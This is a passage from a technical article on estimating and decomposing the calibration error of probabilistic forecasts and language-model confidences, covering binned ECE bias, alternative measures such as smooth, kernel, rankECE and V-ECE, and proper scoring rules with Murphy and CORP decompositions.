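Kumar and colleagues proved that, to estimate the squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of items roughly proportional to the number of bins $B$, while the debiased estimator needs a number roughly proportional to $\sqrt{B}$. Without the correction, every bin adds a positive bias of about $1/N$, for a total of about $B/N$. After the correction, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel. In tests on a recalibrated network with 100 bins, the debiased estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the error on the full evaluation set, but the results with 10 bins were mixed.

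ECE itself has no such simple correction. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating its bias by simulation. They draw new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, compute ECE for each simulation, and subtract the average increase from the observed ECE. This improved the estimates in their experiments, but they have no proof that it works in general. It also removes only part of the bias for a well-calibrated model. The observed accuracy in each bin already differs from the confidence by chance, and the simulation adds a second, independent error of the same size. Two such errors combine to $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of one, so the simulated ECE averages about 1.41 times the observed ECE. For the 200 items in the first table, the correction would lower the expected score from 0.071 to about 0.042, although the true error is zero.

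### How quickly the estimates improve

Using more bins reduces the error hidden by cancellation but increases the noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound both effects by assuming that accuracy changes by at most $L$ times the change in confidence. With $B$ equal-width bins and $N$ items, the hidden error is at most $(1+L)/B$, and the average error from the finite sample is at most $\sqrt{2B\ln 2/N}$. The sum of these bounds is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$.

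At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as many items, while halving the error of an ordinary average takes only four times as many. Futami and Fujisawa argue that no choice of equal-width or equal-mass bins can improve the rate, because treating all the confidences in a bin as equal introduces an error of order $1/B$ however smooth the accuracy curve is. Their formulas give upper limits, and the typical error can be much smaller. With 2,000 items and ten bins, the limit on the sampling error is 0.083, but the expected ECE in the first table is 0.023. A model that uses only a few distinct confidence values avoids the binning error if each value has its own bin, and the noise then falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

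The assumption of gradual change is essential. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a version of an earlier result that applies to every estimator, with or without bins. If a model's confidences can take any value in some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and sample size, there is a pattern of outcomes for which the estimator's average estimate of the squared error is off by at least about 0.125.

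### Confidence intervals

Researchers often put error bars on ECE with the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the observed items with replacement and recomputes the score each time. This shows how much the score varies, but it also adds to the score's bias because it treats the observed accuracies as the true ones and adds a second round of random variation. The simulated correction falls short for the same reason. For a perfectly calibrated model with 200 items and ten bins, the observed ECE averages 0.07 and the bootstrapped ECEs average about 0.10. An interval made from the percentiles of the bootstrapped ECEs will almost never include the true error, which is 0.

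Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, derived an interval for RMS calibration error that avoids this. They start from a debiased estimator that multiplies the errors of different items in the same bin:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\neq j \in b}(y_i-c_i)(y_j-c_j)$$

As before, $c_i$ is an item's confidence and $y_i$ its outcome. The chance errors of two different items are independent, so they average out in the product, leaving only the square of the bin's true gap. Squaring an item's own error would add its variance, so the formula omits those terms. It also omits bins with a single item.

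The random error in $T$ shrinks with the square root of the sample size if the model is miscalibrated, but faster if it is perfectly calibrated. Sun and colleagues therefore use the usual normal interval, adjusted so that it never goes below zero, and include zero only if $T$ is below a threshold calculated for a calibrated model. In simulations with 100 items, this interval contained the true error about as often as intended. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small.

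The bootstrap and the new method led to different conclusions about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The model's estimated RMS error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it doesn't rule out perfect calibration.

Sun and colleagues also asked four open language models the 100 business-ethics questions in MMLU and had them state their confidence. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b was significantly miscalibrated, but the test could easily miss a substantial error, because with 100 items and 20 bins the threshold for a 90% interval works out at an RMS error of about 12%. The threshold also assumes that confidences are spread over the whole scale, so it is probably too high for language models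 that state only a few round numbers.

### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

A simpler check works with any kind of bins and any number of items. It asks what score the model would get if its stated confidences were exactly right:

1. Keep the model's confidences as they are.
2. For each item, draw a random outcome that is "right" with a probability equal to the stated confidence. An answer with confidence 0.8 is then right in 80% of the draws.
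3. Compute ECE from these outcomes, with the same code and the same rule for making bins as for the real score.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
5. Report the average simulated ECE and its 95th percentile beside the observed ECE.

The twenty predictions have an ECE of 0.16 with five equal-width bins. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ECE of 0.145, and it would score 0.16 or more about 46% of the time. The twenty predictions are therefore no evidence of miscalibration, even though accuracy in the top bin is 27.5 points below mean confidence.

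*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* includes a baseline of this kind in its evaluation protocol. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses simulated outcomes to draw a band on the reliability diagram. The band shows how far a calibrated model's curve could deviate from the diagonal by chance.

Subtracting the average simulated ECE from the observed one would correct too much for a miscalibrated model, because the bias is smaller for such models. In the bin of 20 items with a true gap of 0.10, the expected observed gap is 0.118 and the baseline is 0.071. Subtracting leaves 0.047, less than half the true gap. An observed ECE below the 95th percentile doesn't prove that the model is calibrated, since a small test can miss a large error.

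The simulation also assumes that outcomes are independent. If several questions are about the same passage, or the test set includes repeated answers to one question, the model tends to get them right or wrong together. The real score then varies more than the simulated ones, and the baseline is too low. The simulation should instead draw outcomes for related items together, which requires an estimate of how strongly those outcomes are correlated.

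For the 200 questions about dangerous chemicals, the simulated baseline would be about 0.07, so an observed ECE of 0.07 would not suggest miscalibration. To compare the subset with the rest of the benchmark, an evaluator can draw many random sets of 200 from the other 1,800 questions and see how often their ECE is at least as high as the subset's. Because all the sets are the same size, sample size can't explain a difference in ECE, but differences in difficulty or in the model's confidence still could.

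## Measures that do not use fixed bins

Suppose half the questions in a set have the answer yes. A forecaster who gives every question a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 0.51 to every question whose answer is yes and 0.49 to every other question. The two forecasters differ by only 0.01 on each question, but the second has a true calibration error of 0.49, because the answer is always yes at 0.51 and always no at 0.49.

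*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of example to show that true calibration error is discontinuous, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts can raise it from 0 to almost 0.5. Binned ECE is 0 if the two values share a bin and 0.49 if a bin edge separates them.

The jump is partly justified. Anyone who noticed the second forecaster's pattern could replace 0.51 with 1 and 0.49 with 0 and never be wrong, and true calibration error measures that missed opportunity. But for someone who takes the forecasts at face value, the two forecasters are practically the same. The alternatives to ECE differ in whether they count the missed opportunity or treat the two forecasters as nearly equal.

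### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated:

$$d(f) = \min_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)|$$

Here $f(X)$ is the forecast for item $X$, and $g$ is any perfectly calibrated forecaster for the same items. The distance is 0.01 for the forecaster who says 0.49 and 0.51, because changing every forecast to 0.5 makes that forecaster perfectly calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that the distance is also continuous, since changing the forecasts by an average of $\varepsilon$ can change it by at most $\varepsilon$.

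Confidences and outcomes alone do not determine the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster. Suppose a model gives 300 answers with confidence 0.4 and 300 with confidence 0.6, and half of each group are right. ECE is 0.10 if the two groups are in separate bins. If nothing distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones within a group, the nearest calibrated forecaster assigns 0.5 to every answer, and the distance is also 0.10.

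But suppose some feature of the questions distinguishes 50 of the right answers at 0.4 and 50 of the wrong answers at 0.6 from the rest. Moving only these 100 answers to 0.5 leaves 100 right out of 250 at 0.4, 150 right out of 250 at 0.6, and 50 right out of 100 at 0.5. Calibration is then perfect, and the average change across all 600 answers is 0.017. The original list of confidences and outcomes is identical in both cases, so any measure computed from that list gives both the same score.

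Błasiok and colleagues bounded this ambiguity by proving that the largest distance compatible with the confidences and outcomes is at most four times the square root of the smallest. If the smallest possible distance is 0.0001, the true distance could be as high as 0.04. They also proved that no measure that uses only confidences and outcomes can improve on a square-root relationship.

Ordinary ECE still gives an upper limit on the distance, which for any set of bins is at most the binned error plus the width of the widest bin. This is because small changes to the predictions can repair errors that cancel within a narrow bin. When bins are necessary, Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the average bin width to the binned error and shifting all the edges by a random amount. The limit is loose, though. If we treat the twenty predictions from the first section as a whole population, five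 bins give a limit of 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36.

### Smooth and kernel measures

The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, replaces bins with a weight that varies gradually along the confidence scale:

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w(c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)$$

The weight $w$ must stay between −1 and 1, and its slope can't exceed 1. Without the slope limit, the best weight would be +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and with unlimited data this would give the true calibration error. With the limit, nearby confidences get similar weights, so opposite errors at those confidences mostly cancel. The weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

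Błasiok and colleagues showed that this measure is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the data, and that a linear program can compute it. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes it as essentially the best available approximation to the true distance. It requires no choice of bins or bandwidth, but its values are not directly comparable with ECE. For the 600 answers above, the smooth calibration error is 0.01 and ECE is 0.10, so a target such as "below 0.05" would be much easier to meet with the smooth measure.

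A kernel measure compares pairs of items instead. It multiplies the errors of each pair and gives the product more weight if their confidences are close:

$$\text{kCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j (y_i-c_i)(y_j-c_j)\,e^{-|c_i-c_j|}}$$

This weighting function is the Laplace kernel. Błasiok and colleagues proved that, with this kernel, upper and lower limits tie the measure to the distance from calibration. The lower limit fails with the Gaussian kernel, which is just as common in machine learning, and the measure can then be far too small.

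Kernels can also replace the bins in ECE by averaging the errors of items around each point on the confidence scale. Choosing the kernel's width (its bandwidth) involves the same trade-off as choosing the width of a bin. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measure called SmoothECE sets the bandwidth automatically and stays consistent with the distance from calibration. However, its score is still the error after smoothing, not the true calibration error.

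### Cumulative differences

Another approach sorts the items by confidence and keeps a running total of the errors:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - c_i)$$

If we plot $C_k$ against $k/N$, the slope over any stretch is accuracy minus mean confidence for those items. The line stays nearly flat for a calibrated model, falls where the model is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* summarizes the plot with either of two numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric is the line's largest distance from zero, and the Kuiper metric is its highest point minus its lowest, counting the start at zero.

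The Kuiper version is the largest total error in any one stretch of the confidence scale. This stretch acts as a bin whose edges depend on the data. For the twenty predictions, it runs from 0.70 to 0.90 and contains nine answers, five of them right, with a mean confidence of 0.83. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.27, and multiplying that gap by the stretch's share of the predictions (9/20) gives 0.12.

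Chance still pushes the score above zero, but by a known amount. For a perfectly calibrated model, let

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}$$

In large samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version averages about $1.25\sigma$ and the Kuiper version about $1.60\sigma$. With 1,000 items and confidences around 0.8, the Kuiper version averages 0.020, compared with 0.032 for ECE with ten bins. The cumulative score also falls towards zero as the sample grows, whereas ECE does not if the analyst adds bins to keep the number of items in each constant. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which measures calibration across many subpopulations, uses the Kuiper version for this reason and because it needs no tuning.

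Cumulative measures have two weaknesses. First, they are discontinuous, like true calibration error. For example, the Kuiper score is 0 for constant forecasts of 0.5 and 0.245 for forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Second, they give small values when errors alternate in sign, because the errors cancel before a large total builds up. Suppose confidences are spread evenly over a range divided into 50 equal stretches, and the model alternates between being 20 points underconfident and 20 points overconfident from one stretch to the next. The true calibration error is 0.20, but the Kuiper score with unlimited data is only 0.004.

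The score also depends on how tied items, those with the same confidence, are handled. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* puts them in random order, so the score for the twenty predictions can fall anywhere from 0.12 to 0.15. For a language model that states only a few round numbers, adding all tied items in one step is better.

### Measuring the error by correcting it

V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, estimates the true calibration error by testing how much recalibration would help. For the absolute error, it works like this:

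1. Split the items into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four parts. It takes the stated confidence and predicts the probability of success.
3. For each item in the fifth part, check whether the recalibrated value is above or below the stated confidence. If it is above, score the item $y_i - c_i$. If it is below, score it $c_i - y_i$. If the two are equal, score it 0.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the scores.

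Each score is an improvement in loss, under a loss function that always gives the original confidence a loss of zero. The average score estimates calibration error. For example, suppose 70% of the items with confidence 0.8 are right. If the recalibration function gives them any value below 0.8, their average score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which is the true gap. If it gives a value above 0.8, the average is −0.1. The function therefore only has to give a value on the correct side of the original confidence.

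Picking the correct side yields the full gap, no function can yield more, and picking the wrong side yields minus the gap, so a poor fit can only lower the estimate on average. This argument requires held-out data, because a function fitted and tested on the same items would follow their chance errors and count them as real miscalibration, as ECE does with chance errors in its bin accuracies. Noise in the held-out items can still make a single V-ECE estimate too high.

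The same method works for squared error, with the improvement in Brier score as the measure. This version is much stricter because the recalibration function has to give the actual success rate, not just the correct side.

Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 yes/no classifiers for tabular data. They fitted a curve to each classifier's real outcomes and drew new outcomes from the curve, so they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fit and test on the same items overestimated this error in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. The default version of V-ECE, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, typically recovered 84% of the absolute calibration error but only 37% of the squared calibration error.

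The gain over simpler methods was small for absolute error. Default V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, and estimators that reuse the same items ranked the eight models on each dataset better. Most of these classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the results are weak evidence about badly miscalibrated language models. V-ECE is most useful for testing whether a model's calibration error is at least a certain size. It can also divide the error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

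### Comparing neighbours in the ranking

Chatterjee and Barber also sort the items by confidence, but they multiply the errors of neighbours:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(y_i - c_i)(y_{i+1} - c_{i+1})$$

Two neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so they should have nearly the same true gap. Chance errors average out, as in the debiased binned estimator from the previous section, so the formula estimates the squared calibration error. When confidences are tied, Chatterjee and Barber average over all possible orders.

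On average, rankECE lies between zero and the true squared error. With at least four items, its average is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. How far the average falls below the true squared error depends on how much the gap between accuracy and confidence varies along the scale. The shortfall is at most $(V+1)/N$, where $V$ is the sum of all the rises and falls of that gap and $N$ is the number of items. If the gap moves once from +0.2 to −0.2, $V$ is 0.4, and with 1,000 items the shortfall is at most 0.0014.

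This fine resolution makes the estimate noisier. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 distinct confidences near 0.8, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.005, compared with about 0.0007 for the debiased estimator with ten bins. To reject calibration at the 5% level, a test with rankECE would need an estimate above 0.008, which corresponds to an RMS error of 9 percentage points.

Chatterjee and Barber found that, for four sentiment classifiers, rankECE was on average closer to the squared error than binned estimates were. But they didn't correct the binned estimates for noise, and they computed the reference value for the squared error by applying a debiased binned estimator to all 50,000 reviews. Their results show that rankECE avoids the bias of uncorrected bins without tuning, but not that it beats a debiased estimator when accuracy changes gradually with confidence.

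### What no estimator can guarantee

The previous section mentioned that no estimator of squared calibration error is reliable without assumptions. The exact conditions, as Chatterjee and Barber state them, are these:

- The model is fixed in advance, and its possible confidences include every value in some interval around a number $c_0$ between 0 and 1.
- The estimator can be any function of $N$ independently drawn items and their outcomes.
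- There is no restriction on the distribution of items and outcomes.

Then for every $N$, the estimator's average differs from the true squared error by at least $c_0(1-c_0)/2$ in the worst case. When $c_0 = 0.5$, this bound is 0.125, the same value as in the previous section.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, all the confidences lie close to $c_0$ and each answer is right with a probability equal to its confidence, so the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, the test set is a random sample from a huge pool of items drawn from the first situation, with their outcomes now fixed. Each confidence in the pool belongs to a single item that is always right or always wrong, so the squared calibration error is about $c_0(1-c_0)$.

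With a pool of a billion items and a test set of 1,000, the chance of drawing some item more than once is at most 0.05%. Without repeats, test sets from the two situations look exactly alike. The estimator's average must therefore be nearly the same in both situations, so it is off by about half of $c_0(1-c_0)$ or more in at least one of them.

The result is about the worst case. For any one model and population, rankECE approaches the true squared error as the sample grows, but without further assumptions there is no way to know how large a sample is enough. Limiting how much the gap can vary removes the problem, as does using a model with only a few possible confidences. Distance from calibration also avoids it. Changing every forecast to the pool's overall success rate is a tiny change that makes the model calibrated, so the distance is close to zero in both situations.

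### The measures on the same data

The table shows these measures for the twenty predictions and, assuming unlimited data, for the forecaster who says 0.49 and 0.51. The V-ECE rows use two simple recalibration functions and hold out one item at a time. One shifts each confidence by the average error of the remaining items, and the other replaces it with the accuracy of the remaining items in its bin.

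| Measure | Twenty predictions | Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.160 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin for each distinct confidence | 0.280 | 0.490 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.082 | 0.005 |
| Laplace kernel error | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| Cumulative differences, Kuiper version | 0.123 | 0.245 |
| V-ECE, constant shift | 0.060 | 0 |
| V-ECE, accuracies of five bins | −0.055 | −0.490 |
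| rankECE (squared error) | −0.035 | 0.240 |

The values in the second column range from −0.49 to 0.49 for the same forecasts, so a calibration score means little unless the measure is named. The −0.49 is an extreme case of poor fit. The middle bin's accuracy of 0.5 is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the recalibration function picks the wrong side every time. Berta and colleagues would report a negative total as zero. A function that treated the two values separately would recover the full 0.49.

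Like ECE, these measures give no evidence that the model behind the twenty predictions is miscalibrated. If it were perfectly calibrated, the Kuiper score would average about 0.15 by the large-sample formula, which gives somewhat too high a value for so few items. The kernel error would typically be about 0.09. The smooth calibration error would average at least 0.07, because it can't be lower than the absolute value of overconfidence. Chance affects these scores even without bins, so they need a simulated baseline, as ECE does.

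### The item mixture still matters

All these measures use only confidences and outcomes, so they cannot separate the model's behaviour from the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model assigns 0.8 confidence to every question and gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80%, so with unlimited data, ECE, smooth calibration error, the kernel error, the Kuiper score, V-ECE and rankECE are all zero.

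If 80% of the questions are hard, accuracy falls to 71%. Every measure in the list is then 0.09, except rankECE, which is 0.0081, the square of 0.09. Even the distance from calibration, which is not limited to confidences and outcomes, rises from 0 to 0.09. The model has not changed and the measures agree, but their values are specific to this mix of questions.

Detecting the problem requires information about the items. Lane describes a grouping diagram, which divides the items in each bin of a reliability diagram into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible. For this model, it could show the easy and hard questions as separate points at 0.95 and 0.65, while an ordinary reliability diagram of the balanced test shows a single point on the diagonal.

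## Proper scoring rules and what they separate

None of the calibration measures in the previous sections gives a model credit for telling its doubtful answers from its safe ones. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can expect to score best by stating what it believes. Proper scoring rules reward knowledge as well as calibration, and they can be split into parts that measure the two separately.

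### Honesty and expected loss

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but states the probability $p$. The Brier score charges $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The forecaster's expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only if $p = q$. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Misstating a belief by 0.1 in either direction worsens the expected score by 0.01, whatever the belief is.

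A score is proper if the honest statement minimizes expected loss, and strictly proper if only the honest statement does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to at least 1952.

The logarithmic (log) score is also strictly proper. The loss is $-\ln p$ if the event occurs and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The expected loss is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, whose slope in $p$ is zero only at $p=q$.

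Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. The absolute error $|p-y|$ has an expected value of $q + p(1-2q)$, which is linear in $p$, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is always 0 or 1 unless $q$ is exactly 0.5. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect a loss of 0.42 if they state 0.7 and 0.30 if they state 1.

### Proper scores as tangent lines

All proper scores for yes/no events have the same geometry. Let $e(q)$ be the expected loss of an honest forecaster who believes $q$. For the Brier score this is $q(1-q)$, an arch that rises from 0 at $q=0$ to 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $q=1$. Stating $p$ amounts to choosing the line that touches the arch at $p$. The height of that line at 1 is the loss if the event occurs, and its height at 0 is the loss if it does not:

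$$S(p,y) = e(p) + e'(p)\,(y-p)$$

The height of the line at $q$ is the expected loss for someone who believes $q$. Because the arch curves downwards, it lies below each of its tangents except where they touch, so the lowest line at $q$ is the one that touches the arch there. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 but states 0.9 chooses a line that runs from 0.81 at 0 to 0.01 at 1. Its height at 0.7 is 0.25, while the arch is at 0.21, so the misstatement raises the expected loss by 0.04, which is $(0.9-0.7)^2$.

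Conversely, apart from a technical condition about infinite losses, every proper score comes from such a curve, and the score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery proved this for forecasts of any kind of outcome. They treat scores as rewards, so their curves are convex and lie above their tangents. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in 1956 McCarthy characterized proper scores for finitely many outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result in 1971. Savage's paper of the same year made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

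Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing a curve, which determines which errors receive the largest penalties. The log score's curve becomes vertical at 0 and 1, so the loss grows without limit as the forecast probability of an event that happens approaches 0.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the items by stated probability. Let group $j$ contain $n_j$ of the $N$ items, with stated probability $z_j$ and success rate $o_j$, and let $\bar o$ be the success rate over all the items. The formula for expected loss also works for observed frequencies, so the average loss in the group is

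$$(z_j-o_j)^2 + o_j(1-o_j)$$

Now average over the groups. The average of $o_j$ is $\bar o$, and the average of $o_j^2$ is $\bar o^2$ plus the variance of the $o_j$. The second term therefore averages to $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus that variance, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(z_j-o_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(o_j-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

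Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error with one bin for each stated value, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the success rates in those bins differ from the overall rate. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which a forecaster predicting events cannot influence.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 0.3 confidence, of which 20 are right. The success rates are 0.8 and 0.4, and the overall rate is 0.6. In both groups, confidence differs from the success rate by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. Both success rates are 0.2 away from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.04. The table compares these forecasts with two alternatives for the same answers.

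| Stated confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

ECE gives the second and third rows the same score, which is better than the first row's. The Brier score ranks the constant forecast last because that forecast has no resolution.

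Resolution does not always make up for poor reliability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2018) describes an event whose true probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster gives the true probability every time, except that it says 1 when the true probability is 0.55. The reliability penalty (0.034) is then larger than the resolution (0.029), so the forecaster would get a better Brier score by always giving the average probability, 0.3.

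When reliability and resolution are estimated from data, chance differences between the groups raise both. Siegert simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts from this example, and both estimates were about 0.003 too high on average. The bias cancels in the Brier score because the formula subtracts resolution from reliability. The debiased estimator that Kumar and colleagues analysed corrects reliability, and resolution needs almost the same correction.

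Second, the parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if every item in a group has the same stated probability. For the twenty predictions from the first section, the five equal-width bins give 0.039 − 0.009 + 0.240 = 0.270, but the Brier score is 0.256. Binning ignores differences in confidence within each bin, and here the more confident answers in a bin tended to be right more often.

### The same split for other scores

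The decomposition also works for other proper scores. Let $d(p,q)$ be the vertical distance between the tangent at $p$ and the curve, measured at $q$. This is the expected cost of stating $p$ when the probability is $q$. The average loss in group $j$ is then $e(o_j) + d(z_j,o_j)$. A forecaster who always stated $\bar o$ would have an average loss of $e(\bar o)$, which must equal the average of $e(o_j)+d(\bar o,o_j)$. Combining the two gives

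$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,d(z_j,o_j)}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,d(\bar o,o_j)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{e(\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved this for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg had earlier found a similar result for yes/no events. For the Brier score, $d(p,q)=(p-q)^2$, which gives Murphy's formula. For the log score, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the 100 answers at 0.9 and 0.3, the log score is 0.033 − 0.086 + 0.673 = 0.620.

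Both groups have a gap of 0.1, and each contributes half of the Brier score's reliability term. In the log score, the group at 0.9 contributes about two thirds of that term, because its forecasts are near certainty and are wrong twice as often as they should be.

Bröcker also asked when one forecast has at least as much resolution as another under every strictly proper score. It does if someone who had only the first forecast could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first. If this works in neither direction, the ranking may depend on the score. The ranking may also depend on the score if the forecasts are miscalibrated, because better reliability can make up for worse resolution.

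### Fitting a rising curve instead of choosing bins

Murphy's formula needs bins when nearly every item has a different confidence. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show that reliability diagrams of the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, look drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins.

Their alternative, which they call CORP, assumes only that the true success rate never falls as the stated probability rises. It fits a curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, the standard way to compute an isotonic regression:

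1. Sort the items by stated probability, group ties together and compute each group's success rate.
2. If a group has a lower rate than the group before it, merge the two and compute their joint rate.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall.

The merged groups act as bins, but the data determine their number and edges. For the twenty predictions, the algorithm gives this result:

| Stated confidence | Right | Fitted success rate |
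|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 to 0.90 | 7 of 11 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The next step is to compute the score three times, first with the original forecasts, then with the fitted rates, and then with the overall success rate for every item. Miscalibration is how much the score improves from the original forecasts to the fitted rates. Discrimination is how much it improves from the overall rate to the fitted rates. Uncertainty is the score of the overall rate. For the twenty predictions, the three Brier scores are 0.256, 0.202 and 0.240, so miscalibration is 0.054, discrimination is 0.038 and uncertainty is 0.240. For any proper score, the score of the original forecasts exactly equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

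If the success rates already rise with the stated probability, CORP gives the same results as Murphy's decomposition. The rates do rise for the 100 answers at 0.9 and 0.3, so CORP also gives 0.01, 0.04 and 0.24.

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to four ways of forecasting rain in Niamey one day ahead, using 86 days in the rainy season of 2016:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
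|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather-model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Local climate record | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model without a weather model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble of 52 runs of a leading global weather model scored worse than always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. But it had the second-best discrimination, so its forecasts were informative but miscalibrated. When 9 to 20 of the runs (17% to 38%) predicted rain, the fitted probability was 12.5%.

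The differences in miscalibration among the other three are too small to interpret. The algorithm fits the curve to the same outcomes it then scores, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a positive miscalibration value. For comparison, Murphy's reliability with five bins would average about 0.01 for perfectly calibrated forecasts on 86 days. Dimitriadis and colleagues account for this with the kind of band around the diagonal described earlier, based on perfectly calibrated forecasts.

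Assuming that the curve rises can also hide errors. In an earlier example, a model was right on 72% of its answers at 0.62 and 58% at 0.68. The algorithm merges the two groups and gives a miscalibration of 0.005, while Murphy's reliability is 0.01.

### Why ECE rewards vagueness

The full Brier score is proper, but its reliability component and ECE are not. Neither measures resolution, so a forecaster can bring both to zero by discarding information and always stating the base rate, as with the constant forecast of 0.6 in the table above.

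Honest reporting can even have a worse expected ECE than giving the same forecast every time. Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and states each one has an expected ECE of about 0.025 with ten equal-width bins, purely from chance. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.013, because all the items share a bin and the noise averages out. A forecaster who always says 0.51, which is slightly too high on average, still has an expected ECE of only about 0.015.

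Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never raises ECE, smooth calibration error or distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. For binned ECE, this follows from the merging inequality, since identical forecasts share one bin. Even without any intent to cheat, a developer who picks the model or recalibration method with the lowest ECE will tend to favor coarse confidences.

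### Calibration measures that reward honesty

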